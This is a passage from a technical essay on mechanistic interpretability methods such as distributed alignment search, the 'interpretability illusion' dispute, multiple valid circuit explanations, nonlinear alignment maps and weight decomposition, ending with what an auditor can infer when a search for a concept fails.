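One of the paper's examples is a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer only rotates the input by 20°:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose h₁ represents the first input. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the algorithm gives true, since both inputs now count as 1. But the source's h₁ of 0.60 and the base's h₂ of 0.94 add up to 1.54, so the network gives false. This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source, but one is enough to refute an exact match. If we rotate the hidden layer back by 20°, its coordinates are x₁ and x₂, and all 16 combinations agree. Geiger and colleagues call the negative result spurious because the "choice of basis was arbitrary".

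DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed. It rotates the activation, swaps some coordinates and rotates back, so it also works on neuron layers, which cannot be permanently rotated. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a set of perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that has no effect on behaviour. In the original method, the researcher must choose the size of the subspaces. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the sizes along with the rotation, and applies the method to the language model Alpaca.

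Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer ReLU network that had learned to say whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, (w = x) = (y = z). Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. For the first layer, the best results were:

| Variables in the algorithm | Rotated subspaces | Groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Only whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.64 |
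| Which object w is | 0.52 | 0.50 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three searches and were measured on the pairs used for the search. The bottom row still shows that the method does not succeed with every hypothesis. An attempt to split the subspace for w = x into parts that store the individual objects reached only 0.51, so the network seems to compute the relation itself.

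A perfect DAS score can still be misleading about what a subspace represents. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace for whether one word implies another, such as "dog" and "mammal", with an accuracy of 1.00. But this subspace could be split into one part for each word with an accuracy of 0.98. The network had stored the two words separately and had not necessarily computed yet whether one implied the other.

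A flexible search can also find structure that the network has not learned. DAS could not raise accuracy above chance on untrained networks of modest size, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. A rotation has 120 adjustable angles in 16 dimensions and 294,528 in BERT's 768, so success in a large space needs a stronger control.

### The patching illusion

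Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that DAS can find a direction that changes the output as expected although the network does not normally use it. Their smallest example has one input x, the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores the first coordinate. The second is always zero, so it has no effect in normal use, and the third carries the input to the output. Now take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

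| Direction swapped | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction in the third row combines the ignored coordinate with the second coordinate, which is always zero without the swap. The two inputs differ in the ignored coordinate, and the swap writes half of that difference into the second, where it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

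They also show that which direction seems illusory depends on the basis. If the new axes lie along (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 1), each scaled to length 1, the hidden activation becomes (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights become (1.41, 0, 1.73). The supposedly illusory direction is now the first coordinate, which carries the input to the output. The old third coordinate is now a mixture of the new second coordinate, which has an output weight of 0, and the new third, which is always 0, so someone who started with this basis would call that direction the illusory one.

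Checking which swap produces a realistic activation doesn't help either. No input produces (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5). Of the three swaps, only the last produces an activation that occurs in normal use.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object to a test that removes the part of a direction that the next weights ignore (its null-space part) and checks whether the swap still works. For the third coordinate, they calculate an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that the test's inventors consider genuine.

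The objection is right about this network, but its details need correcting. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test ranks it higher. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov's code rescales the remaining part to length 1, which they expect to make matters worse, but the rescaling raises both outputs to 5. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and swapping along that direction always reproduces the source's output. With or without the rescaling, the test can't single out the third coordinate. The test is more informative in a large model, where the next weights act on many directions.

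Makelov and colleagues' main evidence comes from GPT-2. The model has to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to the other person, so the right completion is "Mary". The researchers searched for a direction that represents which name came first, then measured how much a swap along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

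| Part swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of one feedforward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

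Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything. They point out that the measure of preference can fall by half without changing the model's answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

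The more important disagreement is about the feedforward layer. Swapping all its neurons has almost no effect, but swapping one direction among them does have an effect. Perhaps the layer contains two directions that represent the name order and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely. Their best evidence is that they still found such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding one is poor evidence of anything the layer learned in training.

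They also reject rotation as a solution for GPT-2, although it works in the small network. In GPT-2, rotation would mix activations from components with different functions, such as the feedforward layer and the residual stream. This is a reasonable ground for preferring one description, but it comes from the architecture rather than the linear algebra. Similarly, chemists' reasons for keeping core and valence orbitals apart don't follow from the determinant.

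Both sides can accept the result for the residual stream. That direction, found using two sentence templates, still changed about three quarters of the answers when tested on a third template with new names, objects and places. Almost no randomly chosen direction would do this, so the direction captures something about the model that holds for new inputs.

### Many valid explanations

Rotating the basis produces different descriptions that can be converted into each other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked instead for explanations that conflict. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

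They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each had on average 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, which gave 45,543 labelled circuits altogether, each a possible explanation. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that behave like the algorithms' intermediate values under interchange interventions. This gave 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

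Part of this ambiguity comes from requiring every neuron to be a logic gate. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The method would allow both labels, but "it adds the inputs" is a better description than either. XOR is also a very small task, with only four noise-free inputs on which explanations could disagree. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four.

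The explanations based on the 85 circuits are compatible if each claims only that its circuit is sufficient, since the network may contain several ways to get the answer. They conflict when someone presents one circuit as the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, and mention that physicists work with two formulations of classical mechanics. That comparison suits rotated bases better than it suits their circuits, because the two formulations, like rotated bases, can be translated into each other.

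The choice of alignment map adds to the problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can link the same network to the same simple model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if these maps can be any invertible function instead of a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

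If every input produces a different activation, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself, even if the network never computes them. After an intervention, the map only has to find an activation from which the later layers produce the required output. The algorithm is then in the map, so the match gives almost no information about the network.

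Experiments confirmed this. With nonlinear maps, untrained language models reached 100% accuracy on the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used, and the smallest Pythia models matched the algorithm even though they can't solve the task. However, Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on. So the existence of a map shows little, but we can learn something about what training has done from how simple the map can be.

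A rotation can't compute whether w = x, because that takes a nonlinear step. So when a rotation is enough to expose this value, the network must have computed it. This is the best reply to the claim that a basis is only a description. But a network may also represent a variable in a way that no linear map can expose, and a search restricted to rotations would miss it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of such a causal variable in a pretrained language model, although researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence for complicated representations and recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail. It also shows that even linear maps can link unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, a slightly more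 flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Parts taken from the weights

All these methods divide up activations. Researchers at the company Goodfire and their collaborators instead divide up the weights, which do the computing. The method of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

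W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction v and writes along another direction u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. A second network estimates how much each piece matters for each token. Training keeps the number of important pieces small and requires that removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leave the output unchanged. To enforce this, the method searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most.

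The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes an activation on unchanged, shows how this can select a basis. It equals both e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ and u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ, for the same reason that rotating the occupied orbitals leaves the density matrix unchanged. Suppose that French text again gives (3, 4) and computer code gives (−4, 3). Removing e₂e₂ᵀ changes the output for French text to (3, 0), but removing u₂u₂ᵀ leaves it at (3, 4) because French text has no component along u₂. Reproducing the output for either input therefore takes two pieces in the first decomposition and only one in the second, so the method favours the pieces built from u₁ and u₂.

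None of these requirements refers to numbered coordinates, so if engineers rotate the residual stream, the pieces rotate with it, and their number and effects stay the same. In this respect the pieces belong to the network rather than to the coordinates, but they still depend on the inputs. If the activations formed a round Gaussian cloud, each input would need both pieces in either decomposition.

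The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, and offered a better balance between sparsity and accuracy. The method also found attention computations that span several heads, and the researchers used the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Successful edits are good evidence that the pieces do something in the network. But another set of pieces might meet the requirements equally well, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in networks of realistic size.

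### What an audit can conclude

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents some dangerous concept, and finds no dictionary vector for it in an SAE. Another SAE, trained on the same activations from a different random start, might well contain one. The auditor therefore cannot conclude from the missing vector alone that the model does not represent the concept.

A concept that the model uses can be missing from a dictionary for ordinary reasons. Suppose the concept has a strength of 5 but is active for only one activation in 10,000, and the total variance of the activations is 100. The concept contributes about 0.0025 to the variance, or 0.0025% of the total, so an SAE could explain 99% of the variance and still leave it out. The dictionary might also spread the concept over several vectors with other descriptions, or the model might represent it nonlinearly.

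Nelson and colleagues call agreement between training runs a "bare minimum" for uses such as oversight. If the model has true concepts and two runs disagree, at least one run has failed to recover them. Agreement is not sufficient, however, because two SAEs trained on the same data can miss the same rare concept.

An auditor can do better by searching for the concept directly. They can collect inputs that differ only in the concept, use DAS to look for a direction in several layers, and test it on new inputs. Running the same search on an untrained network shows how often the method succeeds when there is nothing to find. *Parasite Features* points out that finding a spurious feature does not rule out the real one.

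To interpret a failed search, the auditor also needs to know how often the method misses concepts that are present. The auditor can estimate this by trying the method on concepts that other tests have shown the model uses. Suppose it finds 60% of them and never reports a concept that is absent. If the auditor initially thought the dangerous concept was 50% likely to be present, a failed search would still leave a 29% probability that it is.
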